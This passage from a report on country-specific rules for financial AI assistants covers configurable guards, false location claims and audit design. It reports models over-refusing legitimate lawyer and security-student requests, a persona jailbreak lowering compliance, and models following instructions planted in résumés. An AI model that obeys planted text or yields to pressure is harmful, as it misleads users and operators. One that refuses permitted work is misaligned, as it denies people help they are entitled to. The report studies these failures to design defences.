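| After training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| After training, with filter | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% |
| **Unseen configurations** | | | |
| Prompt only | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| After training | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| After training, with filter | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |

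Training more than doubled both the share of answers that were helpful and compliant and the share that were helpful but violated the configuration. On seen configurations, the first share rose by 28.3 points and the second by 3.2. The trained model scores higher because a violation subtracts only as much from the score as a compliant answer adds. The two models would score the same if a violation counted about nine times as much as a compliant answer on seen configurations, or about five and a half times as much on unseen ones.

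A broker might well consider an unlawful recommendation more than nine times as bad as a refusal to help. The scoring also gives a violation no weight if the answer is useless to the user, but a regulator could still object to a useless promotion that is misleading. A broker using this method would need to choose its own penalties.

On seen configurations, the filter reduced violations by 2.2 points and compliant help by 6.5 points, so it is worthwhile only if the harm of a violation is at least about three times the benefit of a compliant answer.

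In one example from a smaller, hand-written test, the configuration for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions forbade alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model followed the configuration and wrote about a bar serving juice, coffee and tea. But it also wrote that alcohol is prohibited in those regions, which is untrue of several countries there. Similarly, if a broker's policy is not to sell CFDs in Singapore, a financial model could wrongly state that Singapore's law bans them.

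### Guards for changing rules

Developers have since applied the same idea to guards. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform that accepts a different policy with every request, including which categories to check and how sensitive the check should be. An operator could therefore apply British rules to one customer and Singapore rules to the next without retraining or restarting the guard. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for images, which one product may allow and another restrict.

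A guard that accepts a new policy may still judge by the categories it learned in training. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, tried to prevent this by keeping the content the same while they widened rules, narrowed them or added exemptions, then working out the correct label again after each change. The payments company Ant Group developed their guard, which can check an item against the active rules one by one and name the rule it breaks.

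The team tested the guard on 2,000 examples, 500 in each row of the table below. The "default" label is the one the guard's standard categories would give.

| Default label | Correct label under the active rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Violation | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Allowed | Violation | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Allowed | Allowed | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Violation | Allowed | 73.8% | 72.2% |

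SingGuard averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size. All of the improvement came from catching more violations, since SingGuard was slightly worse at recognising allowed content.

SingGuard still seems to rely heavily on its default categories. It caught violations 19 points less often when those categories would have allowed the content, and approved allowed content 19 points less often when they would have forbidden it. The equivalent gaps for Qwen3-VL-8B were 14 and 21 points. Training on changing rules made the guard catch more violations but apparently didn't make it rely less on its defaults. This is uncertain because the four groups contain different content, and some may be harder to classify.

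Suppose 60 of a model's 1,000 answers break a rule. If the guard performed as it did on this test, it would catch about 40 of those and miss about 20, but it would also block about 170 of the 940 lawful answers. Real traffic contains more easy cases than the test does, so an operator should measure both kinds of error on its own customers' questions.

In slow mode, SingGuard writes out its reasoning and takes 7.3 seconds per item. In hybrid mode, it writes out its reasoning only when its first judgment is uncertain, which cuts the average time to 0.67 seconds and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points.

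### Guards trained on particular laws

Another approach is to train a guard on the law itself. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Compliance Reasoner on the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one permitted and one prohibited case for each chain of provisions, 2,696 in total, and the researchers set aside half for testing. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepSeek's reasoning, then rewarded it for reaching the right verdict in the right format.

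The model's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.9% on the AI Act and from 65.4% to 77.3% on the GDPR. Guessing would score about 50%, and Llama Guard 3 scored 48% on both laws.

It is hard to tell how much law Compliance Reasoner learned. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 59% and 64% on cases it had written, so some cases may be very difficult or have the wrong label. Compliance Reasoner had trained on other cases written by DeepSeek and may have learned to recognise the verdict from habits in DeepSeek's writing. The reward also didn't depend on whether the legal reasoning was correct. Three doctoral students gave a sample of the cases high marks for matching the law, but the cases don't concern financial conduct rules.

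In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on financial rules. They collected 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators and used a large Qwen model to extract the conduct they prohibit. Software grouped the results, and three financial experts revised the groups into 35 types of violation, such as lending fraud and foreign exchange offences. The researchers then generated requests that broke the rules and similar-looking ones that didn't. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements".

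FinGuard is an adapter on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. After ordinary training, the model played two roles. As a guard, it labelled requests and earned a reward for each correct label. As a generator, it wrote new requests and earned the most when about half of the guard's attempts to label them were correct, which kept the requests neither too easy nor too hard.

Experts labelled 1,020 pairs of requests and responses for the test. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row shows what a program would score by flagging everything.

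| Guard | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| Flag everything | 84.4% | 47.2% |

Because 73% of the requests were violations, a guard that flagged every request would score higher than both large general models. FinGuard's score on requests is therefore less impressive than it looks, but its score on responses is strong. A guard that checked only requests would have missed the violations in the 2.9% of pairs where a lawful request got an unlawful response.

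Dou and colleagues also tested whether FinGuard could adapt to policies from institutions it hadn't seen. They trained the guard further on requests that the generator wrote from ten new policy documents. On 100 new requests about consumer rights, F1 rose from 68.4% to 93.6%.

FinGuard caught 52 of the 100 violations before the extra training and 88 after it. Every request in the test was a violation, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test can't show whether FinGuard began to block lawful requests. FinGuard also had to be trained again to learn the new policies, whereas SingGuard can take a new rule as text. FinGuard would therefore be slower to adapt to a sudden rule change, such as the American approval of single-stock perpetuals.

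FinGuard covers one country, one language and the rules in force when the researchers collected them. A company could use the same method for British or Singaporean rules, but it would need each country's documents and experts.

### Leakage and missing rulebooks

A model's original training can lead it to apply one country's norms in another, even without country-specific instructions. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, looked for such norms by asking 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese about matters such as discrimination, commercial legality and China's constitution. AI judges, which the researchers had corrected with feedback from legal experts, decided whether each answer complied with Chinese content rules.

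Chinese models complied more often than foreign ones in every category. The gap was widest on constitutional questions and "socialist core values" and narrower on commercial legality. When a prompt gave the models a dangerous persona and told them not to refuse, compliance fell from 97% to 91% for the Chinese models tested and from 89% to 61% for the foreign ones.

However, five of the eleven foreign models met the researchers' threshold for compliance. Cui and colleagues give exact rates for five Chinese models, which average 89.2%, and five foreign models, which average 88.6%. Claude 4.5, an American model, had the highest rate, at 98.3%. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese models reflect Chinese norms on political subjects, but weak evidence that a model's origin affects its answers about commercial law. On ordinary questions about public rules and services, the language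 of the question affected the answers much more than the developer's nationality did.

Extra training can also cause leakage. If a developer trains a model mostly on British rules, the British loss limit may appear in answers about Singapore. The second condition on π is meant to prevent this. A developer could test for leakage by checking whether training on one country's rules changes the answers for others.

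The developer might have no rulebook at all for small countries. Evidence from the safety configurations and FinGuard's new policies suggests that a model can handle unfamiliar rules, but less reliably than rules it was trained on.

A missing rulebook is especially dangerous with a guard like SingGuard, which allows anything the active rules don't forbid. If an operator has no rules stored for Kenya, the guard receives an empty policy and approves every answer. The software therefore has to distinguish a country that permits a product from one whose rules nobody has loaded. If Kenya's rules haven't been loaded, the assistant can still explain how a CFD works, but it should say that it hasn't checked Kenyan law, and the rule engine should block the trade.

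### What developers tell their models about local law

AI companies also publish general instructions for their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026, describes a chain of command in which models follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, operators (whom OpenAI calls "developers") and users. When it presented the 2025 version, OpenAI ranked its own instructions first, then operators', then users'.

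*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the 2025 guideline "Provide information without giving regulated advice" as developer-level. Under the chain of command, which determines whose instructions the model follows, a licensed broker could therefore lift the restriction for its own assistant, but a user couldn't lift it by claiming to be a professional investor. The chain of command doesn't determine which country's law applies, so a broker whose system prompt allows recommendations still has to make sure that it holds the right licence in each customer's country.

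In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also committed to being open about significant changes it makes to its models' behaviour "due to local laws". This commitment covered OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, so it wouldn't require a broker to disclose the country settings in its assistant. OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, and changes some default behaviour. An operator that relied on the 2025 wording should check it against the new text.

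Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also lets operators restrict what Claude does. But Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should refuse to help an operator break consumer protection law at a user's expense. For example, a broker could stop Claude from discussing contracts for difference with American customers, but Claude should tell those customers that it can't help with that subject.

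Companies vary their AI services by country, although the clearest cases involve whole services or features rather than individual answers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with an age check for users there.

A model's answers can depend on the country where it runs, not just the country where the user is. Releasebot reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't support customers who require the model to run on computers in the United Arab Emirates, wherever their users are. OpenAI plans to retire an older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, from ChatGPT's work product on 23 December, but those customers will keep it. Two offices of the same bank could then get different answers to the same question because their data is processed in different places, even if nobody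 intended this, so the bank would need to test both models.

### The argument for one global standard

Following one fixed standard everywhere would avoid some of these problems. It would have the same advantages as applying the strictest rule to everyone, such as simpler testing, and an operator couldn't loosen the standard by mistake. It would also rule out undisclosed rules for users in certain countries, though an auditor would still have to check that there were none.

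Zhang and colleagues argue that a single standard is too restrictive for some users and that retraining a model for each group costs too much. They propose keeping the adjustable model away from the public. An authorised person at the operator submits a configuration, the model's developer reviews it and changes it if necessary, and users can access only the model with the approved configuration.

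The results also suggest that learning to follow different configurations doesn't weaken a model's ordinary refusals. On four general tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, Llama averaged 98.7% both before and after the training. These tests don't show what would happen if someone got a harmful configuration through the review.

A single standard is also a problem for financial rules because some correct answers differ between countries, as the British and Singapore warnings about CFD losses do. A developer could write a vaguer warning, such as "you may lose some or all of your money, or more", but neither customer would learn from it whether she could lose more than she put in.

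A fixed standard makes more sense for conduct that is illegal almost everywhere, such as helping with fraud or money laundering. A developer could train those refusals into the model for all users and let operators supply the rules that vary, such as margin limits and warnings. The review could also depend on whether a change makes a rule stricter or looser. If Britain raised its minimum margin, the operator could apply the new figure at once, because a mistake would only mean refusing some lawful orders. If Britain lowered it, the operator would wait until a second person had checked the text and the date.

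## False claims about location and how to limit their effect

If an assistant's behaviour depends on the user's country, some users can gain by naming the wrong one. Suppose a broker has one company in London and another in Singapore and assigns customers to them by residence. On the 2,000-share CFD, a customer in Leeds who passes as a Singapore resident might put down $400 instead of the British minimum of $800, and the false claim is easy to type. Users can also mislead the assistant about their location by accident. Accidents can point to a stricter country or a looser one, but people who lie usually pick a country that allows what they want.

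The customer in Leeds would also give up the British limit on her losses. British customers who claim to be "professional clients" similarly accept weaker protection in exchange for lower margin, as the FCA noted when it fined the CFD firm FXTB. A customer who wants the leverage may not think about the weaker protection until she loses money.

### Users, operators and documents

Operators can also gain from claiming a false location, and their claims affect more people because the system prompt applies to every conversation. A broker could falsely tell the model that all its customers are professionals, or that they all have accounts with an affiliate in a country with weak rules.

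CFD firms already do similar things without AI. Some press retail clients to claim professional status and, as the FCA warned in October 2025, redirect them to associated companies in countries without equivalent protections. The FCA valued the British protections at between £267 million and £451 million. Some firms also moved professional clients' money out of segregated accounts, which exposes the clients to larger losses if the firm fails. The FCA (2024) had already told CFD firms that clients who opt up must fully understand what they lose. If a broker relies on a customer's claim to professional status after its own assistant encouraged her to make it, the broker is relying on evidence it helped produce.

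*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Anthropic's models to trust operators more than users, but to give an operator less benefit of the doubt when its instructions could do more harm. A model can't inspect a broker's licences during a conversation, but its developer could ask to see a licence for each country before the broker launches the assistant. The assistant could also tell every customer which company holds her account and which country's protections apply, so that a customer the broker had redirected might notice.

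Documents are a third source of false context. An assistant may read emails, web pages and uploaded files written by people who are neither its user nor its operator. Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to treat instructions in such material as information rather than commands.

Ignoring instructions in documents helps less with location than with other matters. A utility bill contains no instructions, but the address on it could determine which margin applies, so a forged bill would still change the outcome. OpenAI's chain of command has the same limitation, because it ranks instructions by their source and doesn't establish whether a stated fact is true.

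### Who can vouch for a location

The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate because some evidence is about where a person is, such as a network location, and some is about where they live, such as a bill.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | Main weakness | How it should reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The user | A lie costs nothing | As user text |
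| Uploaded bill or letter | Its issuer, if somebody checks with them | The model may not recognise an altered copy | As quoted material, marked as untrusted |
| Network or device location | The network or the device's software | A VPN can change it, and it doesn't show residence | In a field that the application fills in |
| Operator's statement about all its customers | The operator | It may be wrong for one customer, and the operator may profit from it | In the system prompt |
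| Verified customer record | The broker or bank that checked the documents | It goes out of date | In a dated field that the application fills in after login |

The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, should give the model the user's country, the source of that information and the date it was last checked, in a part of the prompt that users can't write to. If a user types "my verified country is Singapore", the model should treat this as the user's own statement. Residence, current location and where the account is held need separate fields.

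A record can also be doubtful without being false. *BVI* (2026) describes a system that checks the credentials of people who phone customers on a bank's behalf. The system treats a revoked credential as hostile, but if a credential has expired, it only withholds the "verified" mark. If it can't reach the revocation records, it tells the customer so. Similarly, a broker's assistant that finds an address nobody has checked for three years could ask the customer to confirm it before treating a mismatch as fraud.

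*TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, lists unacknowledged changes in details between messages as one sign of an unreliable account. If a user says she lives in Leeds, hears about the British margin and then says she lives in Singapore, the later claim deserves less weight than it would have had at the start. But the woman in Singapore could truthfully mention both London and Singapore in one conversation, so the assistant should ask which is her home before assuming she lied.

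### The asymmetry rule

An assistant can't verify most of what users tell it, but it would be useless if it ignored every unverified claim. A reasonable compromise is to let an unverified claim make the assistant stricter, but to let it loosen the rules only if a false claim would do little harm.

Askell and Carlsmith ask for more caution about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions to be more conservative. Suppose the operator allows swearing, but the model receives a message forbidding it. The message claims to come from the operator but may come from the user. The model can comply either way, because it would stop swearing if a user asked.

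OpenAI already applies a similar rule to age. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as stated age and hours of activity. When the company isn't confident, it defaults to the safer teen version, and an adult can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that a new prediction can move an account from the adult version to the teen version. Location is harder to check than age because a selfie doesn't show where someone lives.

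The rule can be written as a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and *H* the harm of acting on it if it is false. The assistant should act on the claim if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p > H / (B + H).

Suppose a user says she lives in Singapore and asks about the margin rules there. An explanation is worth $2 to her if she lives there, and causes 10 cents' worth of confusion if she doesn't. The assistant should explain the rules if *p*, the probability that she lives there, is above 0.10 / 2.10, or about 5%.

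She then asks the assistant to open the CFD with a 10% margin. If she lives in Singapore, the lower margin leaves $400 free, which might be worth $20 to her. If she is really a British retail customer, losing the British protections costs her $500 on average. The threshold is now 500 / 520, or about 96%. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier calculation about when to ask, but most reasonable changes to them would still leave a large gap between the two thresholds.

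A customer who lies has arguably chosen the risk, and Askell and Carlsmith accept that a user who gives false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result. If that reduced the harm to count from $500 to $100, the threshold for the trade would fall to 83%. But a large reduction is hard to justify. Britain imposed the leverage limits partly because many customers would accept the risk willingly, and some customers lie because a firm pressed them to.

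Following the stricter country's rule isn't always safer. For example, if a customer with a Singapore account falsely claims to have a British one, the assistant might wrongly tell her that her losses are limited. So the assistant has to compare the harm each possible mistake could cause, not just how strict each rule is.

Applying stricter rules can also harm a customer who has an open position. If she put down $400 under Singapore's terms and then mentions a move to London, demanding the British minimum at once could force the broker to close her position at a loss. It would be safer to apply the stricter margin to new orders and leave the open position alone until the broker has checked whether she has moved.

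The assistant should treat a claim in a document differently from one the user makes. A user may restrict her own access, but a stranger shouldn't be able to lock her out of her account by sending an email that describes her as a resident of a country where the product is illegal. If the assistant finds such a claim, it can ask her about it before refusing anything.

### When people learn that the claim pays

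The probability that a claim about location is true depends on how the assistant treats it. If a false claim lowers the margin, customers will tell one another, and more of them will make the same claim.

Let *r* be the share of customers who really live in Singapore and *f* the share of the others who claim to. If everyone who lives there says so, then

p = r / (r + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose 1,000 of the broker's customers live in Singapore and the other 9,000 live in Britain. The table also shows the effect of a document check that stops 99% of false claims but fails 2% of honest customers.

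| British customers who claim Singapore | Probability that a claim is true | Probability after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.1%) | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 90 (1%) | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 900 (10%) | 52.6% | 99.1% |
| 4,500 (50%) | 18.2% | 95.6% |

With only nine false claims, the assistant could place the trade based on the customer's statement alone. Once more than 40 of the 9,000 British customers make the false claim, the probability that a claim is true falls below the 96% threshold. A broker that found 99% of claims were true before launch could therefore be badly wrong a month later. If half of the British customers lie, even the documentary check isn't quite good enough.

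The assistant can keep explaining the rules even when many claims about location are false. If every British customer claimed to live in Singapore, 10% of the claims to live there would still be true, which is above the 5% threshold for explaining the rules.

Askell and Carlsmith similarly suggest that the model imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best single way to respond to all of them. They add that the model can decline a request that would do enough harm if the claim were false, even when the particular user is honest. For a financial assistant, the imagined users have to include people who would send the message only because they had heard that it works.

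### How models react to unverified claims

Models don't reliably weigh claims this way by themselves. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models of the kind a law office might run on its own computers to keep case files private. The researchers used 1,000 harmless requests that sound as if they might be harmful, on subjects such as violence and crime. Each model received every request with no introduction, and again after the user claimed to be either a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. In French and German, the researchers tested only the supreme court claim. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

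| Model | English, no claim | English, lawyer | English, court counsel | French, no claim | French, court counsel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The claims clearly raised refusals in three of the models and barely affected Qwen. The effect varied greatly by language. The supreme court claim raised Apertus's refusals by about 24 points in French but by less than two in German. The researchers also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. On this task, the supreme court claim raised Llama's refusals in English from 19% to 69%, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without it.

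Larger models have shown the same pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in an authorised competition. Three models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned it more often when a request sounded dangerous. When the researchers removed the claims from the refused requests and tried them again, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Because they retried only refusals, the rate could hardly have risen, and some of the drop may be chance. Kucherenko and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every request with and without the claim.

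Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authority because people often use false ones to get around safeguards. If so, these false claims have made the assistant less useful to professionals who describe themselves truthfully.

These refusal rates probably don't carry over to finance, because a question about margin doesn't resemble a request for help with violence, and a claim about residence isn't a claim of professional authority. Every request in both studies was legitimate, so neither study shows how often a model would wrongly loosen a rule for someone who lied. The studies do show that a model may react to a claim in the wrong direction, and that the size of the reaction can depend on the user's language. An operator would therefore do better to decide in advance which claims can change which behaviour than to leave this to the model.

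A hiring audit offers more direct evidence that such a design can work. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four models screened 56 résumés. A user without permission to change the hiring rule asked each model to waive a required qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. When the models received only the hiring rule, they complied 65% of the time. A ban on all such changes reduced this to 6%. A list of who could make changes had the same effect when combined with an identifier of the user's role, which the application supplied outside the user's text. When software also marked the user's text to distinguish it from the system's instructions, compliance fell to about 1%.

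The 65% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because nobody had told the models that users couldn't change the rule. Much of the improvement came from telling them who was allowed to do what. The flat ban stopped unauthorised requests just as effectively as the role list, but it also rules out legitimate exceptions. With both the role list and marking, three of the four models complied with every authorised request.

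Marking worked less consistently on text inside documents. Three of the models often followed instructions the researchers had placed in a résumé. Combining marking with a warning greatly reduced this for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the instructions. In all 93 cases where a manipulation attempt reversed a model's decision, the model's stated justification also contained a new error or contradiction. If a false claim misled a broker's assistant, the explanation in the assistant's log might therefore be false too.

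The design suits a broker well, because the broker knows who has logged in and can supply the customer's country in the same way as the role. It is less suitable for a general-purpose assistant, whose provider often has no verified record of the user's country. It also solves only part of the location problem. The application in the audit could determine with certainty whether a user had permission, but a customer can log in correctly and still have an old address on file.

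Roy and colleagues tested a fixed set of requests, but a customer with money at stake may well adapt after a failure and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. For trades, a rule engine that reads the customer record directly should therefore make the final decision, regardless of the model's output.

### The cost to honest customers

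In the example above, the document check wrongly fails 20 of the 1,000 customers who really live in Singapore. Those failures won't be random. Someone who has just arrived, shares a flat in another person's name or fled without papers may fail every time, while a customer who has lived at one address for ten years will always pass.

Travellers should be the easiest group to protect. If a customer's record places her in London but her connection appears to come from Chicago, the assistant shouldn't override the record because of the connection alone. She needs to be able to close a position wherever she appears to be, because blocking her would expose her to the losses the rules are meant to limit.

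People who move to another country have to wait for their recorded location to be updated. Someone who has moved from London to Singapore may have to keep putting down the British margin until she can prove her new address. This is a mild nuisance, since she can still trade.

An assistant can address these concerns by giving information freely but checking transactions. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of AI agents in banking, the agent verifies a customer's identity only if it needs to see or change her records, and at most once per conversation. She must correctly give two of four details: her date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A full name isn't enough. Passing this check shows that she probably owns the account, but knowing an address doesn't prove that she still lives there.

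This answers most of the objection, because the assistant needs little evidence of a user's location to explain a financial product, and refusing to explain has its own drawbacks. It works less well for promotions. A British firm's assistant can explain how a cryptoasset derivative works to someone who may be in Leeds, but it needs better evidence of her location before it promotes one.

Explanations also don't help someone who needs the transaction itself. If a person without documents is trying to open her first bank account, being told how accounts work won't let her receive her wages. The 2014 Payment Accounts Directive gives people legally resident in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, the right to a basic payment account. An assistant that treated a missing address as a failed check could deny someone an account they are legally entitled to.

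Low limits can help, though not with every product. Halving the size of a CFD roughly halves both the benefit and the harm, so the threshold stays about the same. With a payment account, the first few hundred euros a month matter most to the customer, while a small account is of little use to a money launderer. A bank could therefore accept weaker evidence for a small account and raise the limit as better evidence arrives. Staff could review unusual documents that the software can't read.

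## How to audit behaviour that depends on the country

An assistant can wrongly tell Singapore customers that their losses are limited, even if the broker has stored the right rules and checks addresses carefully. An auditor can look for such errors with a paired country test, which uses two prompts that are identical except for the country. The answers should differ if and only if the relevant law differs between the two countries.

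### A worked pair

Suppose a retail customer asks about a CFD on 2,000 shares at $2 each. The auditor writes two versions of the customer's question that differ in one set of facts.

| What differs between the two prompts | Question | Correct answers | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her home and account are both in the UK, or both in Singapore | Could I lose more than the money in my account? | UK: no. Singapore: yes | Yes |
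| Her home and account are both in the UK, or both in Singapore | What do I gain, before charges, if the share rises five cents? | $100 in both | No |
| She lives in London and has a British account, but is at home or visiting Singapore | Could I lose more than the money in my account? | No in both | No |

The last pair checks whether the assistant relies on the wrong connecting factor. An assistant that switched to Singapore's rules because she had boarded a plane would pass the other two pairs but fail this one.

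The test produces two error rates. The missed-change rate is how often the answer stays the same when the law differs. The unwarranted-change rate is how often the answer changes when the law is the same. Combining them into one score can hide a serious fault. If the law differs in only 20 of 200 pairs, an assistant that gives everyone the British answer gets 180 pairs right and scores 90%, though its missed-change rate is 100%.

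The auditor also has to check each answer against the relevant country's rule. An assistant that swapped the two answers in the first row would change its answer with the country, as required, but both answers would be wrong.

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should run each prompt several times. If answers to the British prompt differ from each other as often as they differ from answers to the Singapore prompt, the country probably isn't causing the difference. Both prompts should use the same currency sign and language, because a model may react to either.

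The auditor can test an agent by giving it a simulated account and grading the order it submits, since ReguSim found that a model can state a rule and break it in the same decision. A lawyer in each country should provide the correct answers, with the text and date of the rule. If 2% of those answers were wrong, a perfect assistant would appear to fail about 2% of its tests.

### How many tests are enough

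Suppose an assistant serves 30 countries in ten languages, and the auditor wants to check 50 rules at two dates each. That makes 30 × 50 × 10 × 2 = 30,000 prompts. There are 435 ways to pair 30 countries, so software can make 435,000 comparisons from the answers without more prompts. Grading takes the most time. At five minutes per answer, grading 30,000 answers takes 2,500 hours, even if the auditor runs each prompt only once.

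A smaller plan tests each rule in only one of the ten languages, using the same language for all 30 countries so that the pairs stay comparable. This needs 3,000 prompts and 250 hours. It would catch an assistant that was wrong about British loss limits in every language. If the assistant was wrong about them only in Mandarin, which the woman in Singapore uses, the plan would have a one-in-ten chance of testing that rule in Mandarin and revealing the error.

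An assistant that passes every question in an audit may still fail others. If it fails a proportion *p* of questions, the chance that *n* independent questions produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, about 3/*n*.

| Tests, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Unlawful orders that rate would allow in 100,000 |
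|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The 0.1% limit for 3,000 tests applies to the average error rate over all 30 countries. Each country has only 100 tests, so the limit for Singapore alone is 3%. If the assistant got 2% of Singapore questions wrong, it would still have a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests. An auditor who wants to be 95% confident about all 30 countries at once has to use a limit of about 6.4/*n* for each country, which is 6.4% for 100 tests.

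The bound also assumes that the questions are independent and resemble those users ask. A thousand rewordings of one margin question reveal little about how the assistant handles the rest of the rulebook. After a developer corrects the failures, the auditor needs new questions. Passing the original test would be weak evidence, because the corrections may work only for the questions in it.

### Turning a rulebook into test questions

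Writing thousands of questions by hand is slow, and a general safety test won't contain a particular regulator's rules. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, describe a method that starts from any set of published rules. They applied it to 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including articles 24 and 25 of MiFID II, 2026 guidance from the American broker regulator FINRA, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, and the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models.

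The method works as follows:

1. A program extracts each obligation with the exact passage it came from. Words such as "must" mark it as hard, with a weight of 5, and words such as "should" mark it as soft, with a weight of 1.5.
2. Three models from different companies judge whether an assistant could obey or break the obligation in a single response or tool call. The obligation stays in if at least two agree that it could.
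3. The program writes four test prompts for each remaining obligation. They are a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into a breach. Every model then gets the same prompts.
4. A judging model labels each response compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1), and leaves out responses that didn't engage with the test.
5. The attainment score is 1 minus the weighted average of these values.

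Suppose a model gets two compliant labels, one marginal and one violation on a hard rule, and complies with a soft rule in every test. Its average on the hard rule is 0.375, so its attainment score is 1 − (5 × 0.375) / 6.5, or about 0.71.

Only 25.4% of the obligations in the financial conduct regulations passed the second step, compared with 68.0% of those in the developers' specifications. Conduct regulations mostly bind firms, and a single reply from a model can't fulfil a duty to supervise staff or keep records. For about three-quarters of the regulatory obligations, the auditor therefore has to examine the firm's systems and procedures instead of the assistant's answers.

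The true share may be lower than a quarter. A human expert agreed with the models on four of the six conduct obligations they had accepted. Applying that rate would reduce the share to about 17%, but six is a very small sample.

Rhodes and Singer tested 397 obligations, 46 of them from conduct regulation, after removing tests that would have required prohibited content. The table shows the four older models with complete results. "Change under pressure" compares the scores on direct and pressured requests. That column and the final one cover all the documents.

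| Model | Conduct regulation (95% interval) | Developers' specifications | Change under pressure | Rules kept in all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.795 (0.71–0.87) | 0.835 | +0.007 | 57.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 (0.71–0.87) | 0.849 | +0.029 | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.514 (0.42–0.60) | 0.657 | Not given | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.494 (0.41–0.58) | 0.708 | −0.213 | 28.0% |

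GPT-4o's score fell by more than 0.2 points under pressure, while the Claude models' scores held steady. An auditor who asked only polite, direct questions would have missed that difference. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.09 points higher than GPT-4o on the tests given to both.

The scores have two known biases. Leaving out responses that didn't engage raises the score of a model that avoids hard questions, though the effect was small here. Counting those responses as violations would have lowered the Claude models' scores on OpenAI's specification by two to three points. The second bias lowers scores, because the extraction sometimes dropped a qualifying clause, so a model that correctly relied on an exemption could be scored too low. This matters in finance, where an exemption can decide the answer, as it does for a wealthy American who wants a swap.

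Rhodes and Singer's BMMS combines the American and EU conduct rules into one score, so it can't show whether a model applied FINRA's rule to a customer in Milan. To build a paired country test, an auditor could use the BMMS method to extract matching obligations from two rulebooks, then write each question once for both countries.

### What a change of judge does to a pass mark

A supervisor or a bank's own risk team may want a pass mark, such as 0.75, but whether a model passes can depend on which model judges it. Rhodes and Singer used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main judge, then had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 score samples of the same stored responses. Compared with Claude's scores, Gemini's were 0.037 higher on average and GPT-5.4's were 0.098 lower. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, the highest and lowest scores were 0.216 apart.

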